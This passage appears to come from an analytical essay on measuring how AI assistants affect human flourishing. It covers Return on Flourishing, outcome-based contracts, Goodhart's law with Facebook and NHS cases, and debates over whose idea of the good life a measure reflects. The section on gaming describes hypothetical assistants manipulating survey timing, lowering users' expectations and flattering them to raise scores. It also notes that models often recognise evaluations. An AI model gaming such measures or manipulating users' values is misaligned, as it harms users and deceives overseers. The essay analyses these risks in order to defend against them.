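A company that releases a new model every few months can't wait two years for each result. Ruan and colleagues therefore want indicators that organisations can follow continuously, including records they already keep, such as sickness absence. They warn that some of these are ambiguous. More employees may use a counselling service, for instance, because they are more distressed or because it has become easier to reach.

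The indicators for relationships are more promising. Ruan and colleagues distinguish the time people spend together from the quality of their relationships, which includes feeling close to others and having people to call on for help. Someone can spend fewer hours with friends, or have fewer people to call when ill, before feeling any lonelier, so tracking these changes could give an early warning that a loneliness questionnaire would miss.

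But an early sign that correlates with flourishing isn't always a good substitute for it. People who send more messages to their friends may well have better friendships. If an assistant starts writing Ana's birthday messages for her, she will send more messages, but her friendships may not improve. The number of messages was a useful sign because sending one used to show that she was thinking of someone, and it no longer does when the assistant writes them.

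To validate a marker, researchers would need several long trials of different products, each measuring the product's effect on the marker after a month and on flourishing after a year or two. If the products that raised the marker most also raised flourishing most, the marker would be useful for assessing similar products. It would not be enough to show that people who score higher on the marker also flourish more.

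Researchers could test the benchmarks the same way, by randomly assigning people to models with high or low scores on ImpactBench's learning metrics and measuring what each group could do without help after a year. If people using the high-scoring models had learned more, developers would have a good reason to use the metrics before release. If the groups had learned equally, parents could infer very little from an F for learning.

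### Return on Flourishing

Even a proven benefit may not be worth its cost. Ruan and colleagues, two of whom work at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, propose a measure called Return on Flourishing (RoF), modelled on financial return on investment.

Ruan and colleagues first describe a person's condition with a "Flourishing State Vector", a list of six scores for physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. The planetary score covers the health of the natural world, which VanderWeele's questionnaire leaves out. Character has no score of its own and appears mainly as moral orientation within spiritual well-being. They then take a weighted average of the six scores to get total flourishing, F. The weights can reflect what a society cares about, and a second set can give more importance to people who are worse off. They have not estimated either set from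 data.

The formula for the return is the change in F from one period to the next, divided by the resources invested, C:

RoF = (F after − F before) / C

Suppose a company gives people an assistant that costs £50 per person, and their average flourishing score rises from 6.0 to 6.5 over a year. Over the same year, the average for similar people without the assistant rises from 6.0 to 6.4, perhaps because the economy recovered. Then 0.4 of the 0.5 points would have come anyway, so the assistant's return is 0.1 / 50, or 0.002 points per pound. Crediting it with the whole gain would give 0.5 / 50, or 0.01 points per pound, which is five times too high.

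The formula can also understate a product's benefit. If users' scores fell from 6.0 to 5.9 during a hard winter while non-users' scores fell from 6.0 to 5.7, the return would be negative even though the product had helped users by 0.2 points.

Ruan and colleagues correct for this in words but not in the formula. They write that RoF compares changes with an explicit counterfactual, and their first rule for approving a product requires the counterfactual return to be positive. They also call for pilots with credible comparison groups. Yet the equation has no term for what would have happened otherwise, and in one passage they recommend that pilots assess flourishing before and after a company adopts AI, without mentioning a comparison. A company that copied the equation into a spreadsheet would get the wrong answer. The repair is simple:

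RoF = (users' change − comparison group's change) / C

With random assignment, the comparison group's change is a good estimate of how the users would have changed without the product. In a staggered rollout, the estimate is weaker because the units that get the product first may differ from the rest.

Dividing by cost can also favour a cheap programme that does little for each person. A reminder that costs £1 and raises flourishing by 0.01 points returns 0.01 points per pound. A coaching programme that costs £100 and raises flourishing by 0.5 points returns half as much per pound, although it does each person fifty times as much good. The ratio is useful for spreading a fixed budget over many projects, but it could mislead someone choosing one programme for the nurses on a ward.

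### Five safeguards

Ruan and colleagues do not want a high total to settle the matter. They would normally approve or expand an AI system only if it meets five conditions:

- Its total return is positive compared with what would have happened without it.
- No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed beforehand.
- No group that the system substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
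- The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures, periods and assumptions about cause.
- The system does at least as well as the practical alternatives.

In one example, a firm introduces AI and output rises by 15 per cent while errors fall by 12 per cent, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and a sense of meaning. An ordinary business case would count this as a success. Under the safeguards, the firm would have to redesign the system, for instance by guaranteeing retraining or leaving workers real decisions to make, and then test it again.

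The safeguards are stricter than a geometric mean, which only reduces how much a strength in one dimension can offset a weakness in another. Ana's night post, for example, raised her overall flourishing score slightly while her relationships score fell from 5.5 to 4. A threshold of 5 for relationships would have exposed that loss, but it would miss a fall from 9 to 6, so researchers should also limit how much any dimension may decline.

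Checking every group and dimension also requires a lot of data. Six dimensions and five groups of workers give 30 results. If each had a 5 per cent chance of showing a false loss, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 79 per cent. A small pilot, on the other hand, may find no clear loss in any group only because each group is tiny. The firm therefore needs enough people in each group to rule out a loss it would refuse to accept.

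No field trial has yet tested the framework, and Ruan and colleagues say it is not ready to be the goal an AI system pursues on its own. For now, it is most useful as a list of questions for an organisation that would otherwise consider only productivity.

### Paying suppliers for measured benefit

The Meaning Alignment Institute wants to tie money to such measurements. Its researchers proposed the intermediary described at the start, which would bargain for thousands of chatbot users, and the institute's *Market Intermediaries* explains how it might work.

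Some industries already pay for results. Airlines pay for engine maintenance based on whether the aircraft can fly, and some health insurers pay providers according to patients' health. The institute argues that such contracts are rare because they require that both sides can measure the outcome cheaply and that neither knows much more than the other. AI could interview people about less tangible benefits at low cost. An independent intermediary could then run the assessment so that the supplier doesn't control the figures.

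The institute illustrates the parts of the system with car repairs. An assessor finds out what each customer wants, such as a car that lasts or one that looks good, and later checks whether they got it. A bundler groups customers with similar needs. A contract builder sets a minimum and a maximum price, and the payment within that range depends on the result. A garage that is confident in its work can accept a wider range. A central mechanism assigns the groups to garages based on the garages' bids and past results. A source of finance covers each garage's costs until it is clear whether the repair has held.

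An AI assistant is much harder to assess than a car because the result depends on what the customer does, their family and employer, and luck. Treating the whole before-and-after change as the assistant's effect also becomes expensive when payment depends on it. Suppose an intermediary pays an AI company £20 for every tenth of a point that each of 10,000 customers gains. If their average rises by 0.5 points and 0.4 of that would have happened anyway, the company receives £1,000,000 for a benefit worth £200,000 under the contract.

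To find the right amount, the intermediary needs a comparison group. It could randomly choose 1,000 of the people who signed up and ask them to wait a year. Comparing final flourishing scores would still leave a margin of error of about 0.11 points either way. If the true benefit were 0.1 points, the payment could easily be anywhere from nothing to about £420,000. Adjusting for people's starting scores would narrow this range, and minimum and maximum prices would protect both sides from extreme payments. But the closer together those price limits are, the less the supplier gains by helping people more.

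The contract would also need a common unit of benefit. The institute wants to judge benefit by what each customer values, and suggests that people could keep a profile of which of their sources of meaning are fulfilled. An intermediary would have to decide how much to pay for Ana's dinners compared with another customer's return to painting. It could pay the same amount for each goal a customer reaches, but it would have to agree on the goals before the supplier starts work.

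The institute chose people's social lives for its first experiment. It planned to recruit 200 people, ask them what they find meaningful in their time with others, match them with events and group outings, and direct payments to the organisers. The assessor would check in with participants repeatedly. The institute intended to measure whether the service avoided problems such as isolation, and how satisfied people were with their matches compared with what they would have done without it.

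This last comparison has the same weakness as MIT's survey if participants have to imagine what they would have done otherwise. Assigning half of them at random to find their own events would be better, but 100 people in each group are too few to detect a modest change in overall flourishing. For the pilot to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in final scores, that difference would have to be almost 0.7 points, about the gap between employed and unemployed people. A pilot of that size is better suited to simpler questions, such as whether people turn up to the events and whether, three months later, they are still seeing anyone they met there.

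## How a flourishing measure can be gamed

Suppose a contract pays an AI company £20 for every tenth of a point a customer's flourishing score rises. The company can then earn more by raising scores without improving anyone's life. Rankings and letter grades create a similar incentive because better scores attract customers.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in the context of monetary policy, that a reliable pattern in the data tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a number counts in social decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it monitors.

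Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- Regressional: no measure is exact, so choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors. A hospital that buys whichever of twenty assistants did best in trials will probably find that the trial flattered the winner.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Among nurses who sleep between five and eight hours, each extra hour might go with higher flourishing. An assistant that extended the trend would tell Ana to sleep for eleven.
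- Causal: someone raises the measure without affecting what made it informative. People with close friends go to more social events, so attendance is a fair sign of friendship. If an assistant fills Ana's calendar with events, her attendance rises, but she may not get to know anyone better.
- Adversarial: someone with different aims exploits the measure. In a story that may be only a legend, British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding them. A company paid for improvement could similarly survey new customers on a bad day, so that they start with low scores.

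Only the adversarial kind requires an opponent. An honest developer can run into all the others.

### Why the best score is probably too high

Suppose a product's score is its true benefit plus an error. Across products, the benefit and the error both average zero, are unrelated and follow a bell curve. The expected benefit of a product with a given score is then:

expected benefit = score × variance of benefit / (variance of benefit + variance of error)

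If true benefit and measurement error vary equally, the expected true benefit is half the score, so a product chosen for a score of 4 has an expected true benefit of 2. This happens even when the measure is unbiased and nobody cheats, because a buyer who picks a high-scoring product is more likely to get one whose score was raised by error.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct, because a buyer who knows how noisy the scores are can adjust for the noise with Bayesian statistics. The adjustment can change which product looks best. Suppose a rival scored only 3, but in a larger trial whose error variance was a quarter of the variance of benefit. Its expected benefit would be 3 × 1/1.25 = 2.4, which makes it the better choice.

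Very large errors are more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of pushing a score ever higher depends on how often such errors occur. Doing so can become useless for the true goal ("weak Goodhart") or harmful to it ("strong Goodhart").

As a rough illustration, suppose benefit and ordinary error each have a standard deviation of 1, and one product in a hundred also flatters its users into giving it 6 extra points. A product that scores 4 then has an expected benefit of about 1.5, but one that scores 6 almost certainly flatters its users, so its expected benefit is close to zero. If the flattery also harms people, a buyer who chooses only the highest-scoring product will leave its users worse off.

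### Four ways to raise a score without helping anyone

A company can raise its users' average flourishing score by changing who answers the survey. Suppose 1,000 users average 6.5, and the unhappiest 100 of them average 3. If those 100 stop logging in and the company surveys only active users, the average rises to 6.9. The company could also discourage people with serious problems from signing up.

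The company could raise its scores by changing how people answer, without anyone having to lie. It could send the relationship questions on Sunday evening, after many users have eaten with their families. It could congratulate Ana on three months of progress just before the first question, or have the assistant ask the questions itself, so that a low rating feels rude.

**Changing what people want.** As the SEIQoL example showed, a personal score can rise when people care less about whatever is going badly. An assistant could exploit this by telling Ana, each time she cancels a walk, that letting old friends go is a sign of maturity. Lowered expectations can also raise scores on fixed questionnaires. This is the hardest kind of gaming to detect, because the answers are sincere and some people do outgrow their friends.

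Benchmark rubrics reward particular features of a reply, so a developer could raise a model's score by training it to end every answer with a list of steps and a kind word about family. This can also happen unintentionally. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and a model trained with it then gives longer answers that are no better.

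### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed to encourage friends and family to interact. Mark Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with others, and he said he expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation of internal documents, found a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

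Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score gave one point for a like, five for a reaction or a reshare without text, and thirty for a significant comment or message. It also applied multipliers based on how the people involved were connected. Without the multipliers, a photograph of a newborn with 200 likes and 10 significant comments would earn 500 points. A political insult with 20 likes and 40 significant comments would earn 1,220, even if all the comments were angry.

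The change had some of the effects Facebook wanted. People spent less time on the site, comments fell more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant ones. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many thought their feeds had got worse.

Publishers and politicians had meanwhile learned what drew comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative. Facebook's data scientists wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. In 2020 the company stopped boosting civic and health posts based on how likely they were to spread through long chains of reshares. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the fix if it materially reduced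 meaningful social interactions. By then, the company was putting the metric ahead of the well-being it was supposed to represent. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades and that a ranking change had not caused them.

Later studies mostly agree with the internal research, though they can't isolate the cause as well. Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, tracked American users' engagement with 1,231 news sites from 2017 to 2020. They found two major shifts, which they link to two updates of the feed, though other events in those years may have contributed. Both times, liberals and conservatives diverged further in the news they engaged with, and the quality of that news fell.

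Shaw's *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* uses Facebook's 2018 update to estimate the effect of connecting users more closely with like-minded people. For every 1 per cent increase in such connection, the engagement advantage of unreliable articles over reliable ones grew by 0.41 per cent. This estimate attributes the update's effects to these closer connections, but Facebook also changed how much comments and reshares counted.

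Removing the ranking altogether might not have helped either. Fraxanet and colleagues cite an experiment around the 2020 US election in which a chronological feed may have shown people more untrustworthy political content. The internal documents are the best evidence of gaming because they record political parties describing how and why they changed their posts.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

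In some cases, outsiders could check a public service's official figures. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, studied one such case, the star ratings that the English health service introduced in 2001. Each organisation received a single published rating based on about 50 kinds of target, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs.

Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some reached only 40 per cent in that time. After the target became central to the ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent. But inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to less than eight minutes. Services also defined life-threatening emergencies differently, and the share of emergency calls they put in that category ranged from under 10 per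 cent to over 50 per cent.

Hospital emergency departments had a four-hour waiting-time target. In 2004–05 they officially met it for 96 per cent of patients, while only 77 per cent of patients in an independent survey reported waiting less than four hours. Patients can misremember, but other evidence also points to gaming. Some hospitals brought in extra staff or cancelled operations during the weeks when performance was measured. Others kept patients outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them in time.

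Some of the worst harm occurred in care that had no target. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. An AI company scored on VanderWeele's questionnaire, which leaves out autonomy, could similarly raise its score by taking over its users' decisions.

The targets probably did some good as well. By March 2003, almost none of the patients waiting for a planned hospital admission in England had officially waited more than a year. The share was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (Bevan, 2009) argues that the improvements were real. Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the reported gain was real, because nobody had systematically audited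 the data.

### When happiness becomes a policy goal

A government that aims to maximise a national happiness index faces similar problems. Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, accept that researchers have become much better at measuring well-being, but oppose making total well-being the goal of policy. They object that this approach ignores the incentives of people in government and reduces citizens to "metric stations".

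Bruno Frey and Jana Gallus (2013) argue in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* that once a happiness index becomes a policy goal, citizens have a reason to answer strategically and governments have a reason to manipulate it. The index then no longer reflects how happy people are.

The argument is more convincing about governments than about citizens. A government can choose the questions, the season and which people to count, and the English health service shows how organisations behave when their future depends on their figures. A single citizen can hardly change a national average, and a single customer can hardly change the payment under the AI contract. If one of 10,000 customers understated her improvement by a point to lower the bill, the payment would fall by £200, or 2p per customer. Strategic answers become a serious risk mainly when many people have the same motive or someone organises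 them. For example, users who feared losing a free assistant might all exaggerate how much it had helped.

### What the defences stop and what they miss

Using several measures makes it harder to exploit the flaws of any one. If four measures have independent errors of equal size, their average has a quarter of the error variance of a single measure. A product that averages 4 across the four measures then has an expected benefit of 3.2, compared with 2 for a product that scores 4 on a single measure. But four questionnaires that Ana fills in herself are not independent, because gratitude to the assistant could raise her answers on all of them. Her hours of sleep or her sister's account would add more information. Several measures can also all omit the same thing. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the clinical quality of their intensive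 care for adults. And a second measure achieves little if nobody acts on it, as with Facebook's user surveys.

Ruan and colleagues recommend minimum levels in each domain, which prevent a company from offsetting harm to users' relationships with gains in their finances. However, minimum levels encourage people to concentrate on cases near the threshold. Some ambulance services allegedly moved depots from the countryside to towns, which helped them meet a 75 per cent target but left rural patients waiting longer. If an AI company had to keep 80 per cent of its users above 5 for relationships, it would gain most from helping people at 4.8 and nothing from helping someone go from 1 to 4. Publishing the full distribution of scores would make such neglect visible.

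Hidden or rotating questions make it harder to train a model on the exact test or coach users on the answers. Bevan and Hood suggest announcing the procedure in advance but revealing the details only afterwards. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know where a camera is but not whether it is on. Testers could draw each year's questions at random from a large pool. But scores may then change because the questions did, and any questions the testers keep for comparison become easier to game.

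Current models often recognise evaluations, and hiding the questions doesn't prevent this. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) addresses the problem this poses for oversight. Hiding the questions also doesn't help with a measure like Goal Attainment Scaling, because Ana has to know the goals she sets.

Independent data collection prevents a company from editing the results or choosing who answers and on which day. Confidentiality also helps, and Ruan and colleagues want employers to see only combined results so that workers can answer honestly. But neither measure can undo the assistant's influence on people before the interview. If the assistant has taught Ana to expect less, she will sincerely tell any interviewer that she is content.

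The people who collect the data also need to be independent in practice. In the Soviet Union, officials who supervised factories often tolerated or encouraged gaming because they too wanted the production figures to look good. An assessor whose fee rises with the reported benefit would have a similar interest. Bevan and Hood recommend supplementing statistics with random visits, partly because staff often tell inspectors about problems. For an AI product, assessors could interview some users at length and speak to the company's employees.

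Delayed follow-up can reveal improvements staged for the measurement period, such as the extra hospital staff. Assessors could survey users on a random date six months later, including some who have stopped using the product, to see whether a cheerful first month led to lasting benefits. The survey would not detect a lasting change in what people want, and those who fared worst may not reply.

The remaining defence is to use scores to diagnose problems rather than to reward performance, which reduces the motive to cheat. Bevan and Hood borrow the idea that most indicators are "tin openers" rather than "dials", meaning that they show that something needs investigating but do not measure performance accurately enough to decide a bonus. A fall in users' relationship scores would then lead to interviews with those users rather than a fine. Stutzer similarly recommends using well-being research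 to diagnose social problems and compare institutions, as evidence for democratic debate.

Using a measure only for diagnosis may not change much, though. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) report in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that all the UK countries had the same eight-minute ambulance target, but only England made it part of a published ranking. Bevan and Hood report that hospital waiting times generally did not improve in the countries without star ratings. An AI company that faces no consequences may likewise read a worrying report and carry on as before. A published score is also hard to keep purely diagnostic, since customers will use it to choose between products.

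A flourishing measure would be most vulnerable to gaming if an AI system were trained to maximise it. Ruan and colleagues warn against letting a flourishing score override people's rights, but they also propose adding flourishing to the objectives that AI systems optimise and giving it more weight as AI advances. A system that searches millions of possible replies for a higher score is likely to find more of the measure's errors than a hospital manager would.

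If a contract must pay for results, a reasonable compromise is to use most measures for diagnosis and tie payment to only a few. An outside body would collect these at unannounced times, from users and a randomly assigned comparison group. The supplier could still profit by teaching users to want less, so the outside body should also read some of their conversations with the AI, with their consent.

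## Who decides what counts as flourishing

Even a measure that nobody could game would reflect somebody's idea of a good life. Suppose Ana's hospital buys only AI assistants that score well on flourishing and requires its nurses to arrange their shifts through one. Whoever chose the measure's domains and weights would then influence the advice she gets, although she never agreed to their choices.

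### Does measuring flourishing impose a view of the good life?

The argument that it does has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone has to choose which domains a measure covers and how much each counts, and these choices are judgements about what makes a life good.
2. Reasonable people disagree about those judgements.
3. Scores shape products that many people cannot avoid.
4. So a flourishing measure used at scale imposes some people's view of the good life on others.

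The first premise is hard to deny. The night job raised Ana's average score when the questionnaire included money and lowered it when money was left out, so the choice of domains decided whether the job looked good for her. Giving every domain equal weight is also a judgement. Researchers can avoid weights by reporting each domain separately, but they still have to choose the domains.

VanderWeele's domains of flourishing have wide appeal, but people who agree that a domain matters can still disagree about what it involves. Skytland and colleagues, who built the Christian version of the Flourishing AI Benchmark, regard health as stewardship of one's body and money as something God entrusts to people to use in serving others. A secular financial adviser would also call financial stability important, but might tell a client in debt to stop giving to charity. The American philosopher John Rawls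 thought such disagreements would persist among careful, honest people because the evidence is complex, moral concepts are vague and people's experiences differ.

The third premise is the least certain. Laukkonen and colleagues report that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, and that Google's AI summaries reach more than two billion. But there is little evidence so far that developers redesign their models to do well on flourishing tests. Who uses the score also matters. Because Ana can ignore a published ranking but can't easily ignore her employer's rule, the argument is much stronger against the hospital's policy than against publishing the scores.

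### Should institutions stay neutral?

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that citizens should not use state power to impose their religion or philosophy on one another, and that laws on the most basic matters should rest on reasons all reasonable citizens could accept. To compare how people are doing, he proposed looking at "primary goods", which are useful for almost any plan of life. They include rights, opportunities, income and the social conditions for self-respect, and he considered adding leisure time. With leisure included, an assessor could count a parent's free evenings without judging whether to spend them with the children, at church or playing computer games.

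Rawls was writing about states, whereas a private company may promote a religion or a diet. Extending his principle to AI companies requires a further argument that their influence is as hard to escape as the law. Primary goods also leave out much of what a measure of flourishing should capture, as Sen objected. For example, two nurses might have equal pay and free time, but one might be in constant pain.

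Joseph Raz rejected neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and defended perfectionism, the view that governments may promote good ways of living. He argued that people need worthwhile options to direct their own lives, and that many options exist only because a society maintains them. Ana could not be a nurse without hospitals, training and a shared understanding of what nurses do. A government that refused to judge which options are worthwhile would have no basis for deciding which to support. Raz also thought there are many good but incompatible ways to live, and he generally preferred subsidies and encouragement to coercion.

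On Raz's view, an assistant could reasonably tell the woman who keeps house for her brother about the free literacy class. But his argument gives autonomy a special place, and some people don't consider it central to a good life. Martha Nussbaum objected in *Perfectionist Liberalism and Political Liberalism* (2011) that a state that officially endorses such an ideal shows those citizens too little respect. The convert who joined a monastery, for example, has promised to obey his abbot, and a questionnaire that gave higher scores to people who make their own decisions would lower his score for keeping that promise.

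### A list of capabilities or a public debate?

The capability approach can avoid this difficulty, because researchers can ask whether the monk is free to leave instead of how often he makes his own decisions. But Nussbaum and Sen disagree about who should decide which capabilities matter.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum defends a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, play and control over one's surroundings. She wants governments to guarantee everyone a minimum level of each, and she does not accept more of one as compensation for too little of another. People remain free not to use a capability, so a monk who has access to food may choose to fast. The list is open to revision, and she keeps it general so that each country can work out the details. She argues that praising "freedom" without listing which freedoms matter gives little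 guidance, because some freedoms are trivial and others, such as an employer's freedom to harass staff, are harmful.

Sen replied in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004) that he objects to "one pre-determined canonical list" that theorists draw up without public discussion, not to lists in general. He thinks the right list depends on its purpose, and that people learn what matters to them partly by debating it.

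Sen and Nussbaum's disagreement matters most when some people have no voice in the debate. If the men in the housekeeper's village decide that girls don't need to read, Nussbaum's list gives grounds to object. Sen could answer that a discussion without women is not proper public reasoning. But if he requires that everyone be able to take part, he comes close to accepting a short list that includes education and free speech. Nussbaum still needs public debate to decide how much play or practical reason is enough. A measure of flourishing could combine the two approaches by fixing a few minimums in advance and leaving the other domains and the weights to debate.

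### Bhutan's index

Bhutan has gone further than most countries in adopting an official view of the good life. In the 1970s its king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, declared that gross national happiness mattered more than gross national product. *A Short Guide to Gross National Happiness Index* (Karma Ura, Sabina Alkire and colleagues, 2012) describes the resulting index, which has 33 indicators in nine equally weighted domains: psychological well-being, health, education, time use, culture, governance, community, ecology and living standards.

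Each indicator has a threshold for having enough, and going above it earns nothing extra. The index classes people as happy if they have enough in at least 66 per cent of the weighted indicators. The formula is:

index = 1 − (share of people not yet happy × average share of indicators in which they lack enough)

In 2010, 59.1 per cent of people were not yet happy, and on average they lacked enough in 43.4 per cent of the indicators:

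1 − 0.591 × 0.434 = 0.74

The index reflects Bhutan's Buddhist culture more openly than VanderWeele's questionnaire reflects any tradition. Researchers ask people how often they pray, meditate and consider karma, and how much importance they give to *driglam namzha*, a traditional code of etiquette and dress. However, spirituality makes up only 3.7 per cent of the total weight and the code 2.2 per cent. Someone who cares about neither can still count as happy, because people don't need to do well on every indicator. The drawback is that a person could fall short on every indicator of health, living standards and psychological well-being and still count as happy by doing well in the other six domains.

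Bhutan's history shows why a minority might still distrust such an index. In the late 1980s, the government enforced the dress code and stopped teaching Nepali in schools. Over the following years, about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people fled or were expelled. The index came much later, so it did not cause this. But its surveys cover only people living in Bhutan, so the refugees' loss doesn't lower the score. Anyone who sets up a flourishing measure should decide whose lives it covers as carefully as which domains it includes.

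### When people adopt the metric's values

A measure can also change what people want, even if nobody forces it on them. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a form of value collapse in which an institution or product offers people a simplified version of their own values, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate their decisions. For example, someone might buy a fitness tracker to feel healthier and end up caring mainly about their step count.

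Nguyen draws on Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's research into rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants had more reason to work out what they wanted from a legal education, since schools differed in their aims. Once there was a single ranking, many applicants just tried to get into the highest-ranked school. Nguyen objects that they had let someone else decide what they should value. Institutions need numbers that mean the same thing everywhere, so the numbers leave out the details that make a value suit a particular person.

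People might get more caught up in a flourishing score than in a step count because it seems to cover a whole life. If an app showed Ana that her relationships score was below the national average, she might start choosing weekend plans that would raise it. She could do this while answering every question honestly, so the defences against gaming would not help.

Nguyen argues mainly from examples, and nobody has measured how often flourishing scores have this effect. A score can also broaden someone's view. A man who has thought only about his salary for years may realise that he has no friends when he answers a question about friendship. The danger is greatest when people see their scores constantly and compare them with other people's. Researchers can reduce it by using the scores to assess products without showing users their own totals.

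### The technocracy objection

Some happiness economists, including Richard Layard, have proposed ranking public policies by how much life satisfaction they produce per pound. In *Happiness economics as technocracy* (2020), Ramandeep Singh and Anna Alexandrova criticise this kind of project for turning political questions into technical ones, with economists deciding what well-being is and how to measure it while citizens mainly supply the data.

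Layard's side can reasonably reply that governments already rely on experts to estimate the costs and benefits of policies, usually in money, and that life satisfaction at least lets people judge their own lives. Elected politicians can also reject the economists' advice. But people who rate their lives from 0 to 10 have not agreed that governments should maximise the ratings. Ana might give her life a 6 and still want her government to put fairness first.

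The objection is stronger against AI companies, because users can't vote out a company's managers, but it does not rule out measurement. Alexandrova has since worked with Mark Fabian and others on a different approach, in which researchers developed an account of thriving in financial hardship together with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, and people who had lived through hardship. This approach takes longer than using an existing questionnaire, and its results may not apply to other groups.

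### The dispute over faith

The Flourishing AI Benchmark includes faith as a domain of flourishing. Hilliard and colleagues give two main reasons for this. The first is that research by the Barna Group, which studies religion in America, found that people with an active church community tend to flourish more in other parts of life. The second is that many religious people consider communion with God central to flourishing.

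The first reason does not support a separate domain for faith. If faith helps people flourish by improving their health and friendships, the benefit already shows up in those domains. VanderWeele treated religious community as a pathway to flourishing, like family and work, rather than as one of its main components. The second reason is better, because a measure without faith leaves out what some people care about most. But it only supports counting faith for those people, whereas the benchmark counts it for everyone.

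Including faith lowered the overall score of OpenAI's o3 from 78 to 72 in 2025, because the model scored only 43 for faith. Without faith, the leading models would have stayed in the same order, since they all did poorly on it, but developers would have had different incentives. Because the benchmark uses a geometric mean, raising o3's faith score by ten points would add about 2.2 points to its total, while raising its health score by ten would add only 1.2.

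The scoring rubric is more troubling than the domain. Judges award a point if a reply strongly encourages or persuades users to act in line with the dimension being graded, and more than a third of the points are for referring to that dimension's principles and agreeing with them. This may be harmless for health, but for faith it could reward a model for making people more religious. In the rubric's defence, the faith judge grades only replies it rates as relevant, and many of the faith questions come from people asking for spiritual help, such as someone who feels lost on their spiritual path.

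Skytland and colleagues argue that leaving faith out is not neutral either. They think current models default to "Procedural Secularism", which avoids religious commitments, puts individual autonomy first and uses the language of therapy. In one example, a user asks how to forgive a close friend, and a typical reply recommends journaling and a therapist and presents forgiveness as good for the user's healing. That reply scores well on the general benchmark but badly on the Christian one, which gives higher scores to replies that cite the Bible and suggest prayer. Across the 20 models they tested on both benchmarks, the average score was 17 points lower on the Christian one, and 31 points lower for faith.

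The example supports their claim, since "forgive because it will heal you" is a particular view of forgiveness. The drop in scores is weaker evidence, because a judge with Christian criteria will give lower marks to replies not written for Christians, and a judge with Muslim or Buddhist criteria would probably do the same. Skytland and colleagues themselves say that the scores measure how closely replies fit a chosen outlook, not whether the outlook is correct.

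Gloo also has a stake in the result. It advertises that its own models, trained on Christian material, beat others by more than 30 points on faith. According to Semafor's *Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger wants to Christianize Silicon Valley with AI* (2025), Gloo's executive chairman, Pat Gelsinger, has described his life's mission as improving everyone's quality of life and hastening "the coming of Christ's return". This stake is a good reason for someone else to set the criteria if a hospital or government wants to use the scores, though it doesn't refute Gloo's arguments.

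Testing whether models treat religions fairly would be less controversial. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* reports that when people ask for guidance on converting, models encourage them towards some faiths and away from others. An atheist and a Christian could both object to that, and could also agree that an assistant should understand a user's religion. Nick Skytland of Gloo gives money as an example in Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* (2026). He says most models concentrate on saving and profit, while many churches also teach generosity. If Ana gave a tenth of her pay to her church, a good assistant would plan her budget around that, but it would have no reason to suggest it if she didn't.

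### Who decides now

AI companies currently make most of these decisions in the documents they write to guide their models. In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Anthropic's model to care about people's long-term well-being and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that the constitution's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which summarises an earlier version, says that models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid "steering users with an agenda".

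Both companies therefore promise to respect autonomy, but that is also a position on what counts as flourishing. A critic in Lawfare calls Anthropic's constitution aggressively "WEIRD", meaning Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic, because it emphasises privacy, individual well-being and "people's autonomy and right to self-determination". Amanda Askell, its main author, replies in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that people across cultures share some ethics, such as disliking manipulation and wanting others to look out for them "without being paternalistic". She is probably right about manipulation. But families and cultures differ greatly over when looking out for someone becomes paternalistic, so Claude can't use the shared principle to decide what to do when Ana's mother would have told her to refuse the night job.

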